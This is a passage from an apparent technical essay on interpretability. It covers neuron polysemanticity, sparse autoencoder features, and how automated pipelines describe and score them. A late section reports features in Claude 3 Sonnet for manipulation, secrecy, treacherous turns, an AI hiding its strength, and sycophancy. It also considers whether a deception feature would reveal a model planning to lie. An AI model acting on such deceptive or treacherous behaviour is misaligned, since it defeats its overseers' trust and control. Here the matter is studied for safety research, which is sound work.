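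The essay's evidence against arbitrary packing is more persuasive than its evidence for single meanings. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should have more mixed neurons. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had coarser neurons instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has neurons for particular cars. These are image networks, so language models could differ.

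Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits, and a neuron with small related offshoots still counts as having one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one views as "one thing". We therefore can't use the 90% figure to decide where to draw the line between one meaning and several, because the figure already depends on that decision. Some researchers also doubt the essay's larger claims. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

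Tigges and colleagues used the criteria of cause and effect together. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, they traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later neurons used its output, then grouped these pathways into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had only one mode or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The tracing separates these two modes, even though it would be easy to invent a label covering both, since Colorado has tornadoes and both "Colorado" and "tornado" end in "ado". Tigges and colleagues also conclude that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

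They also tested prediction, using AI agents to write a description of each neuron. With a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a loose label such as "passages" would separate most text about tunnels from most other text. A harder test was to write new text from the description, and some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. That is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but a neuron could have other triggers that its description leaves out.

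These results mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that the weak ones matter little. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss and found that Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons on each token, compared with 7.8% in the original study. Describing only the strongest activations in those models would miss more of what the neurons contribute.

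Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's Fellows programme, focused on the effects of neurons. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique for identifying the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, to read what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

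This neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its triggers, but it has a single effect. It has one meaning if "the next word is John" counts as a meaning, but arguably two if the meaning includes who or what the name refers to, because the tool and the evangelist share only a name. The same ambiguity affects Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, since a neuron can pass that test and still fire for many unrelated reasons.

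The result also depends on the lens. It measures how much a small change at one point in the model affects what comes later, averaged over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some positions add noise that corrupts this average, and they developed an improved lens. The readings have some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both their triggers and their effects. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

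It is unclear how much of this applies to autoencoder features. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features are not just copies of neurons. The transit feature also comes from the residual stream, where Linsefors still expects something like superposition. Apparent mixtures in autoencoder features might still have ordinary explanations like the V shape, but someone would have to look for them in each feature.

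### Whether the model uses the feature

A neuron is a working part of the model, but an autoencoder feature comes from a second network and could have one clear meaning without being something the model uses. Grindrod compares this to printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting every sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and the same pieces could rebuild many words, but the pieces would have nothing to do with what the words mean. Similarly, features' ability to rebuild a model's activations is weak evidence that they are its units of meaning. Grindrod accepts that their interpretability is better evidence.

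The strong feature hypothesis is the view that a model represents everything it computes with as directions, and that each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If it were true, a complete list of features would describe the whole model. Plenty of evidence supports the much weaker claim that models represent many concepts as directions. But a model might also keep a count of how many times it has repeated some internal step. The count would have a single, simple role, but it would match nothing in the text, so nobody could discover its meaning by reading the examples that activate it.

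Conversely, a thought experiment suggests that a feature can have an obvious meaning that the model doesn't use. Imagine a network that draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those numbers describe. An autoencoder trained on the second half might well find a "giraffe" feature and an "elephant" feature, because each request produces one of a limited set of patterns. Yet nothing in the second half deals specifically with giraffes. Given the right fifty numbers, it could draw a unicorn even if its training data contained none.

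The "giraffe" feature would do well on all the simpler tests. It would fire only on requests for giraffes, those requests would be the common cause of its activations, and switching it on would make the network draw a giraffe. The problem would appear only if someone traced how later layers use the direction and found that they read size, furriness and tail length separately. Conversely, a neuron for long tails would fire on many different animals and look polysemantic to anyone who expected one neuron per animal. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists "compositional representation without features" as one way neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

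Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that language models are quite different from this network. A language model handles a huge variety of tasks, and any one passage involves only a few of them, so its underlying variables are probably sparse. An autoencoder with a limited number of features also doesn't have enough to represent every combination of size, furriness and tail length along with everything else it has to reconstruct, so it may do better to learn the variables themselves. This reply is weaker for very wide autoencoders, which have room for more combinations.

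The same doubt applies to the transit feature. Bridges, tunnels and ferries often appear in similar passages, so an autoencoder could learn a feature for that pattern in the text even if the model's later layers used several narrower variables. To rule this out, researchers would need to find later parts of the model that use the feature's direction as a whole, and use it the same way for a tunnel as for a wormhole.

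## How are features found, described and scored?

The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features. Nobody can read the examples for that many, so language models write most feature labels and grade them as well. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model and its autoencoder over a large body of text and record where each feature fires.
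2. Collect activating examples for each feature, usually the ones where it fires most strongly.
3. Have a language model, the explainer, read the examples and write a description.
4. Give the description to another language model, the scorer, which predicts where the feature fires in text the explainer has not seen.
5. Compute a score from how well the predictions match the real activations.

### Writing the description

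Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version of this procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the open model Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, 15% never fired on this text. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% never fired, so some features may fire only after a lot of preceding text.

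Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. Describing a million features at these settings costs about $200. The researchers expect the method to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text, which they left for later work. This particularly affects abstract features. The hedging feature in Gemma-2-2B, for example, depends on the equivalent of 32 equally influential tokens, so a 32-token example may leave out part of what makes it fire.

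The choice of examples also affects the description. An explainer given only the strongest examples tends to produce a short, specific description that misses many of the weaker activations. If the examples come from the whole range of activation strengths, the description covers more of the weaker activations but can be too broad to be useful. When Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions across the whole range, those written from the strongest examples alone scored lower on average.

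### Finding a feature for a particular concept

A researcher who wants a feature for deception has to start with the concept and look for a matching feature. The quickest way is to search the feature descriptions for "deception", but some descriptions may be wrong, and the search misses features whose descriptions use other words.

Templeton and colleagues mostly used prompts to find features. For example, they gave the model "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at which features fired most strongly on "Bridge". The top five were features for the Golden Gate Bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks. All five fit the prompt, so testing a single prompt isn't enough to distinguish them.

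To narrow the choice, they kept features that fired on every prompt in a set about the concept, then removed those that also fired on "negative" prompts about something else. They found a feature for unsafe code by training a linear classifier on feature activations to distinguish secure from vulnerable code. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that automates this kind of search, in which one AI agent looks for "marker" features for each category of text and another describes them. Any such comparison rules out only the alternatives that appear in its negative texts. For example, if all the deceptive prompts involve an accusation and none of the negative ones do, a feature for accusations will also pass.

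Researchers can also look for features that affect a particular answer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much less likely "Sacramento" became relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, though the California feature was only the 97th most active.

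Testing every feature this way is slow, so they also used an estimate called attribution:

attribution of feature *i* = fᵢ × (**g** · **d**ᵢ)

Here fᵢ and **d**ᵢ are the feature's activation and direction, as before, and **g** is the gradient of the model's preference with respect to the residual stream. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest measured effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. Templeton and colleagues admit they picked a favourable example, and other prompts gave less informative features.

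### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The oldest of the automated scores is simulation. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer reads the description and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations pₜ and the real ones aₜ, where p̄ and ā are their averages:

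r = Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)(aₜ − ā) / √( Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)² × Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² )

Suppose a feature's activations on the four words "crossed the Bay Bridge" are 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the scorer predicts 0, 0, 0 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. If it predicts 0, 0, 4 and 0, the correlation is −0.33. Descriptions therefore score higher in simulation when they identify the exact token. This standard is hard to meet for a feature that depends on a whole passage, since a description can identify the right kind of passage without indicating which word the feature will fire on.

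Researchers usually run simulation only on texts where the feature fires somewhere, with extra weight on the strongest examples. The negative cases are the tokens in those texts on which the feature doesn't fire. Paulo and colleagues object that these texts are less than 0.01% of the relevant ones for a typical feature, so the score doesn't measure whether a description wrongly covers the rest.

In detection, their alternative, the scorer judges only whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. They used 100 passages on which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it does not fire. The table shows a smaller, invented test of the label "transit infrastructure".

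| Passage | Does the feature fire? | Scorer's prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every train has to cross one bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ferry leaves at noon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delays in the underwater tunnel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The ship entered the wormhole | Yes | No | No |
| Put the bolt in through-hole B | Yes | No | No |
| Simmer the lentils for an hour | No | No | Yes |
| The home side won 2–0 | No | No | Yes |
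| A new roof for the bus depot | No | Yes | No |
| Attach your tax form here | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves fell all through October | No | No | Yes |

The scorer is right about three of the five passages on which the feature fires and four of the five on which it doesn't. The detection score is the average of these two rates, (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7, and guessing would score 0.5 on average. If the scorer judges the concept correctly, the concept is present in 60% of the feature's firings, so the first rate is the feature's specificity for the label. The second rate depends on how the tester chose the passages on which the feature doesn't fire. If the tester had used another recipe instead of the bus depot passage, the detection score would have been 0.8.

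The score does not measure the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of passages matching the label on which the feature fires. In the table that share is three in four, but the feature fires on half of all the passages there, far more than in ordinary text. If it fired on one passage in 1,000 and the scorer's two rates stayed the same, then out of 100,000 passages the label would match 60 on which the feature fires and 19,980 on which it is silent. The sensitivity would be about 0.3%.

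Fuzzing resembles detection but tests individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. A description that names the right words but omits their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. For example, the one-layer model had features that fire on "the" in text about biology. The description "the word 'the'" would help a scorer recognise correct marks, but in a detection test it would match nearly every English passage.

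Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fit a total of 700 passages. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The ratings may have favoured fuzzing, because the top rating was for descriptions that account for the activating tokens, which is close to what fuzzing tests. Fuzzing and detection have a clearer advantage over simulation in cost. Scoring 100,000 features with a Llama 70B model costs about $680 for fuzzing and $590 for detection, but between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. A high score is not enough to show that a feature is meaningful, because Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and randomised models.

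### The two rubrics

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description matched text on which the feature fires. A 0 means the description is irrelevant to the text, and a 1 means it is only vaguely related or applies elsewhere in the passage. A 2 means it is loosely related to the highlighted words or fits the text near them, and a 3 means it cleanly identifies the highlighted words. By this measure, randomly chosen features were significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer.

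The rubric applies only to text on which the feature fires, so it measures specificity. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, partly because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. A feature may also be narrower than its examples suggest, so it may not respond reliably to text chosen to match its label. They add that this problem gets harder "the more abstract the features are". Tian and colleagues later measured sensitivity with generated text, but only on passages similar to a feature's known examples.

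The rubric in He, Shu and colleagues (2024), *Llama Scope*, rates how consistent a feature's examples are. GPT-4o read the 20 strongest examples for each of 768 features in Llama-3.1-8B, wrote a description and gave a monosemanticity score:

- 5: a clear pattern with no exceptions
- 4: a clear pattern with one or two exceptions
- 3: a clear overall pattern, but with quite a few exceptions
- 2: a broad theme without much structure
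- 1: no pattern

This score measures only whether a feature's strongest examples seem to have one thing in common, which the previous section showed can depend on how loosely one describes them. It doesn't take into account weak activations, new text or passages where the feature is inactive. He and colleagues also checked some features by hand and agreed that about 10% were uninterpretable. They did not try to separate scores of 2 to 5 because the distinctions were too hard to draw. For an abstract feature, the difference between a 2 and a 5 could be whether its examples share a single meaning or only a vague theme.

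### FADE

A description can fail in several ways, and a single number does not show which. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses four measures.

| Measure | Texts with the concept | Texts without it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes them from the description | Random natural text | Sensitivity to newly written examples |
| Responsiveness | Natural text that a language model rates as expressing the concept | Natural text that it rates as lacking the concept | Whether the feature fires more strongly when the concept is present |
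| Purity | Same as responsiveness | Same as responsiveness | Specificity, especially at high activations |
| Faithfulness | Text the model writes while researchers change the feature's activation | Text it writes with the feature set to zero | Effect on the output |

Clarity and responsiveness are both calculated by pairing every text that has the concept with every text that lacks it. If A is the share of pairs in which the feature fires more strongly on the text with the concept, the score is |2A − 1|. For example, four texts with the concept and five without it make 20 pairs. If the feature fires more strongly on the text with the concept in 17 of them, A is 0.85 and the score is 0.7.

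Purity is the average precision of the texts when ranked from highest to lowest activation. Suppose the first, second and fourth of five texts contain the concept. At those positions, the share of texts so far that contain it is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92. Faithfulness is the largest rise in the share of outputs that express the concept, divided by the largest rise possible. If the share goes from 10% to 28%, it rises 18 percentage points out of a possible 90, so faithfulness is 0.18/0.9 = 0.2.

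One feature that Puri and colleagues studied fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". The description scores low on clarity because new sentences about belts don't activate the feature. It scores high on responsiveness and purity because the natural examples that activate the feature most strongly do contain the word. Many autoencoder features had this combination of scores, which suggests that their descriptions were close to the right concept but too imprecise to predict new cases. Features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B had higher average purity than the model's neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67).

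Puri and colleagues also compared FADE with simulation, using existing descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Choosing units by simulation score could therefore favor those that respond to several things.

Their comparison of layers covers only neurons in Gemma-2-2B:

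| Measure | Layer 3 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Responsiveness | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Purity | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.025 |

Layer 12 was the hardest to describe, and Puri and colleagues found that many of the 50 neurons they read there were highly polysemantic. Abstraction may not explain the low scores, because the average nonlocality of autoencoder features in this model levels off near layer 12 and stays high in later layers, where the scores recover. Puri and colleagues had also tuned their description method on layer 20, which may have raised that layer's scores.

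Two of FADE's design choices limit what it can show about abstract features. First, it discards texts that only partly express the concept. These are the hardest to rate, and GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on only 45% of them, but they may define the boundary of an abstract concept. Second, a feature with several unrelated meanings, such as "trains or pine cones", could still get high scores if its description covers them all. FADE therefore tests whether a description is accurate more than whether a feature is monosemantic.

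### Semantic regexes and labeled datasets

Describing features in a more formal language can make lists of unrelated meanings easier to spot. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces ordinary descriptions with patterns modelled on regular expressions, which programmers use to search text. A pattern can match an exact string ("symbol"), any form of a word ("lexeme") or any member of a category ("field"). For example, `[:lexeme color:]` matches "colors" and "coloring", while `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". A pattern can also specify a context, so that "green" counts in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". A vertical bar separates alternatives.

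On features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, these patterns were about as accurate as two common kinds of ordinary description but shorter, with a median length of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139. The patterns also roughly indicate how abstract a feature is, since a field covers more surface forms than a lexeme or a symbol. But they are only as precise as the words inside them, so `[:field deception:]` is no clearer about what counts as deception than the label "deception" is.

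Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, avoided descriptions altogether. They used datasets in which every text or word already has a class, such as a news topic or an emotion, and measured how differently a unit's activations are distributed in each class. If there are *k* classes, Pᵢ is the distribution of activations in class *i*, M is the average of these distributions and H is entropy, then the separability of the unit is:

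D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(Pᵢ)] / log₂ k )

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The average D over all units was higher in a 16,000-feature autoencoder than in the original activations of Gemma-2-2B on all five datasets. It rose from 0.366 to 0.650 for news topics and from 0.405 to 0.621 for encyclopedia categories, but only from 0.322 to 0.431 for emotions. Emotions are arguably the most abstract of these classes, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

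This score uses a different idea of monosemanticity. A feature that always fires weakly on sports and strongly on business gets a high score, even though the topics are unrelated. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because someone who knows how strongly the feature fired can still tell the topics apart. A feature that fires on only one class automatically gets a 1, which would include a feature that fires only once. Sparse features may therefore score higher for reasons that have little to do with their meaning.

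### Explainers that run experiments

Since 2025, several systems have let the explainer test its description on new text and revise it. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a feature's ten strongest examples and had it propose four explanations. GPT-5 then wrote a test sentence for each explanation and was shown how strongly the feature fired on it. It could then accept, reject or revise the explanation, or try another sentence. If several unrelated explanations remained, the final description included them all.

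They compared the results with descriptions in the style of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the description, that activate the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the ten examples. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on other examples with high, medium and low activations. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

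| Layer | Generative accuracy: Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy: SAGE | Predictive accuracy: Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Each row covers only ten features, so individual figures are uncertain, but generative accuracy also improved in every layer tested in two other models. Predictive accuracy improved less, which suggests that the new descriptions mainly help in writing text that activates the feature. Narrowing a description can have this effect. In three of the four examples that Han and colleagues discuss, the new description replaced a broad category with particular words. One feature had been labeled as firing on English negative contractions, but it detected "can't" and did not fire on "won't" or "don't". Another,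 labeled as firing on land-based habitats and animals, mainly detected the word "terrestrial".

Generative accuracy does not penalise a description that is too narrow, because every sentence written from the description can activate the feature even if the description omits other triggers. DAFI, the agent Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Input to Output*, tests each description on prompts that should activate the feature and on "boundary" prompts that are close in meaning but should not. A language model writes both kinds from the description. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a description that succeeds on 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second gets 2 × 0.9 × 0.5/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64.

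On 100 features in Gemma-2-2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. DAFI revises its descriptions using this same score, which probably explains some of its lead. It also uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, while the explainer in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline reads 1,280 tokens of examples. Boundary prompts can catch a description that is too broad, but they still leave out triggers unrelated to the description.

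DAFI describes a feature's effect on the output separately from its triggers. Of 215 features with good descriptions of both, 70.7% had triggers and effects with different meanings. Most of the differences made sense. For example, one feature fires on talk of tourism and makes the model more likely to name destinations such as Malibu. Liu and colleagues found no connection between triggers and effect for 7% of the features, including one that fires on "progress" and makes British words such as "whilst" more likely.

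Another approach is to train an explainer that doesn't need examples. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, added a feature's direction to a model's residual stream partway through its layers and trained the later layers to write the feature's description. The training data were 12,000 to 48,000 descriptions from Neuronpedia, and the test used features the model had not seen. With 12,000 training descriptions and features about a quarter of the way through the layers, the new descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's 15% of the time in a 1-billion-parameter model and 49% of the time in a 27-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, agreement fell to 20% for features at layer 53, near the end.

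The trained explainer doesn't need to search a corpus for each new feature, but it was trained on descriptions that other models wrote after reading text that strongly activated the features. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with those descriptions does not prove a new description correct. For example, if a feature fires only on "can't" but Neuronpedia labels it "negative contractions", an explainer that correctly writes "can't" could lose credit.

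## Do more capable models yield abstract features with a single meaning?

The one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 had little abstract knowledge for an autoencoder to find. Templeton and colleagues expected to find more in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, released in March 2024. Their study, published that May, is still the main evidence that a capable model has abstract features with a single meaning, although more capable models have since come out.

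A model can represent a concept even if the autoencoder has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but "Scaling Monosemanticity" found features for only about 60% of them in its largest autoencoder. Several features can also represent a concept together. In one of the paper's examples, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would jointly identify New York City. A more capable model probably represents more abstract concepts, but an autoencoder need not have a separate feature for each one.

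### Three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Many features in the larger two never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Autoencoder | Features | Never fired | Features that fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million |
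| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture. If some of the model's abstract concepts are in that remainder, studying the features will not reveal them.

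The specificity ratings covered four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. All four matched their labels closely at strong activations and less closely at weak ones. Many weak activations were still on related topics. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. This fits a single graded meaning, but the team had chosen all four features for their straightforward interpretations and wrote that features with more abstract or nuanced meanings were harder to assess quantitatively.

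They also compared random features with random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of 100 features and 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to predict activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. The researchers read the examples for another 50 of each and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

Because these samples were random, the result applies to typical features, not just hand-picked ones. But a typical feature may be a simple one that fires on a single word, and an average over 100 features does not show how the abstract ones scored. The comparison also covers only one model, so it shows that Claude 3 Sonnet's features are easier to interpret than its neurons, but not whether they are easier to interpret than a weaker model's features.

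### The code error feature

Templeton and colleagues wrote test inputs by hand to study more abstract features. They looked for features that fire on code, because they could say precisely whether code was correct. One feature fires on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, and they tried to rule out narrower explanations for why it fires.

| Input | Does the feature fire? | Explanation this counts against |
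|---|---|---|
| "rihgt" in C and in Scheme | Yes | It detects errors in Python only |
| "rihgt" in directions written in English | No | It detects typing mistakes in general |
| `1 / 0` | Yes | It detects misspelled names in code |
| `repeat("hello", -1)`, which asks for a message to appear −1 times | Yes | It detects misspelled names in code |

In ordinary text, the feature also fired on array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, false assertions such as `1==2`, and programs that exit with an error code. These examples share no word or symbol, so the probes are good evidence that the feature does not depend on one word, one programming language or one type of mistake.

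All the code probes look like terminal sessions, with a prompt such as `>>>` or `$` before each command, while the English typo appears in a message to a chatbot. The feature could therefore be inactive on the English typo either because the text is not code or because it doesn't look like a terminal session. Testing the same misspelling in a comment inside the Python session would have distinguished these explanations.

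Most of the faulty inputs would also make the computer print an error message, so the feature might represent the expectation of a message instead of the mistake. The `repeat` example is some evidence against this, because Python accepts −1 there and prints nothing, although the model might still expect an error. A clearer test would be a function called `add` that subtracts, which is a bug but produces no message. The exit codes suggest that the feature doesn't represent only mistakes, because a correct program can exit with an error code to report, say, a missing file. "Something has gone wrong in a program" might describe the feature better than "errors in code".

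The team suspected that many other features represent particular kinds of error, and did not claim that this one fires on all of them. It could therefore have high specificity for errors in code but low sensitivity. Setting the feature's activation by hand changed how the model responded to bugs, which is evidence about the feature's effect on the model rather than about when it fires.

The code error feature was also unusual in covering many programming languages. Other features that fired on elements of Python syntax sometimes fired on Java, a related language, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. Templeton and colleagues guessed that more abstract features are more likely to cover many languages, but the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found.

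### The addition feature

The study's best-controlled test is of the feature that fires on the names of functions that add numbers. The team wrote two short programs that define `foo` as x + y and `goo` as x * y, then define a third function, `bar`, which calls `foo` in one program and `goo` in the other. When the program later uses `bar`, the feature fires only if `bar` calls `foo`.

The programs differ by only one letter, in the body of `bar`. Both include a plus sign, and neither includes the word "add". A feature that responded to vocabulary or to the general topic would respond the same way to both, so this one must depend on what `bar` does. The feature was also among the ten with the highest attribution when the model had to work out the result of code containing an addition function, which suggests that the model uses it in the calculation.

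It is less clear which operations activate the feature. In Python, the plus sign also joins pieces of text, and `sum([x, y])` adds two numbers without a plus sign. Testing these cases would distinguish a feature for adding numbers from one for functions that use the plus operator. Both would be abstract, but they would activate on different code.

This feature and the code error feature show that a 2024 model could have features that follow an abstract property through changes of wording. But the team searched among a million features for interesting ones and reported those that stood out, so we can't use these examples to estimate what share of features labeled with an abstract concept would pass similar tests.

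The method also relies on being certain that a small edit has removed the concept. A tester can be certain of this in code, where changing one letter can stop a function from adding. Most abstract concepts lack this property. For example, it is much harder to be certain that a one-letter change to a conversation has made a deceptive speaker honest.

### Emotions, images and deception

In a smaller example, the researchers gave the model the text 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. A feature for sadness was active on the last two words and was one of the two features that most increased the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" as the next word. The prompt contains no word for sadness, so the feature must have responded to an inference about John.

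The most active features on the same prompt included one that fires on the word "alone" and one that fires on "be" in phrases such as "want to be". Features for single words and features for inferred meanings were therefore active in the same layer. If an abstract feature gets a clean label because its examples happen to share a word, a single prompt may not reveal the mistake. For instance, the feature for a desire to be alone was active from the word "alone" onwards, so this prompt cannot show whether the feature responds to the desire or to the word.

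Images are useful for testing features without words. A feature for insecure code fired on pictures of people getting past security measures. A feature for backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system) fired on pictures of hidden cameras, concealed audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive inside.

But the images make the labels less certain. A hidden camera is not a backdoor, but "secret access" and "concealed devices" would each cover both. A wrapped birthday present is concealed but gives nobody secret access, and a stolen password gives secret access without any device. Without tests on inputs like these, where the feature should stay inactive if a given label is right, the images support a broad meaning but don't show which one.

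Templeton and colleagues also found features for manipulation, secrecy, treacherous turns (in which an AI system cooperates until it can safely stop), and an AI system that bides its time and hides its strength. For most of these, they presented some of the texts that activated the feature most strongly and described what happened when they steered the model. They did not report controls like the English typo or the function that calls `goo`. They therefore tested the meaning of the features most relevant to AI safety less rigorously than that of the code features.

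Two features, labeled "sycophantic praise" and "sarcastic praise", show why such tests would help. Both kinds of text call somebody brilliant, so features that tell them apart may be responding to tone. They may also be responding partly to the kind of text, because the printed examples of sycophancy are lines of dialogue, while most of those of sarcasm are comments from an internet forum. Testing the features on sarcastic dialogue and sincere flattery from a forum would help distinguish these explanations.

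Even a feature whose only meaning was deception might not show that a model was deceiving anyone. The researchers caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying differ. A feature that fires on every description of a liar would be monosemantic, but it would fire just as readily when the model reads about a liar in a novel as when the model itself plans to lie.

### Trained and randomised models

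The study of Claude 3 Sonnet had no comparison model, so it cannot show whether capability was responsible for what the team found. Heap and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on five versions of the models:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced every set of weights
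- a copy with random weights but the original embeddings
- the model as it was before training began
- the control, a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

Each autoencoder had 32 active features per token. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and tested the descriptions by fuzzing. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

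Scores rose with model size in every version except the control, where they stayed near chance. The smallest randomised models scored well below their trained counterparts, which agrees with an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer models. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and the curves for trained and randomised models overlapped at 6.9 billion parameters.

People can describe some features of a network with random weights, partly because the text going into it already has structure. Each token has its own embedding, which stays the same every time the token appears, and the residual stream carries that embedding forward through the layers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires only on "Robert". The description "the name Robert" would get a very high score, although the network has learned nothing about people or names.

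Heap and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of this argument. Suppose the input to a layer is

**x** = D**z** + **ε**

where **z** is a list of concept strengths that are mostly zero, D is a matrix that gives each concept its direction, and **ε** is a little noise. If a random layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, its output is

W**x** = (WD)**z** + W**ε**

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse list **z** unchanged. An autoencoder may therefore find the same concepts before and after the layer. Real networks also apply non-linear steps such as ReLU. In small experiments, the researchers found that a random two-layer network seemed to make its inputs sparser, even when the inputs had no sparse structure. They leave open whether this effect or the preservation of existing sparsity matters more in transformers.

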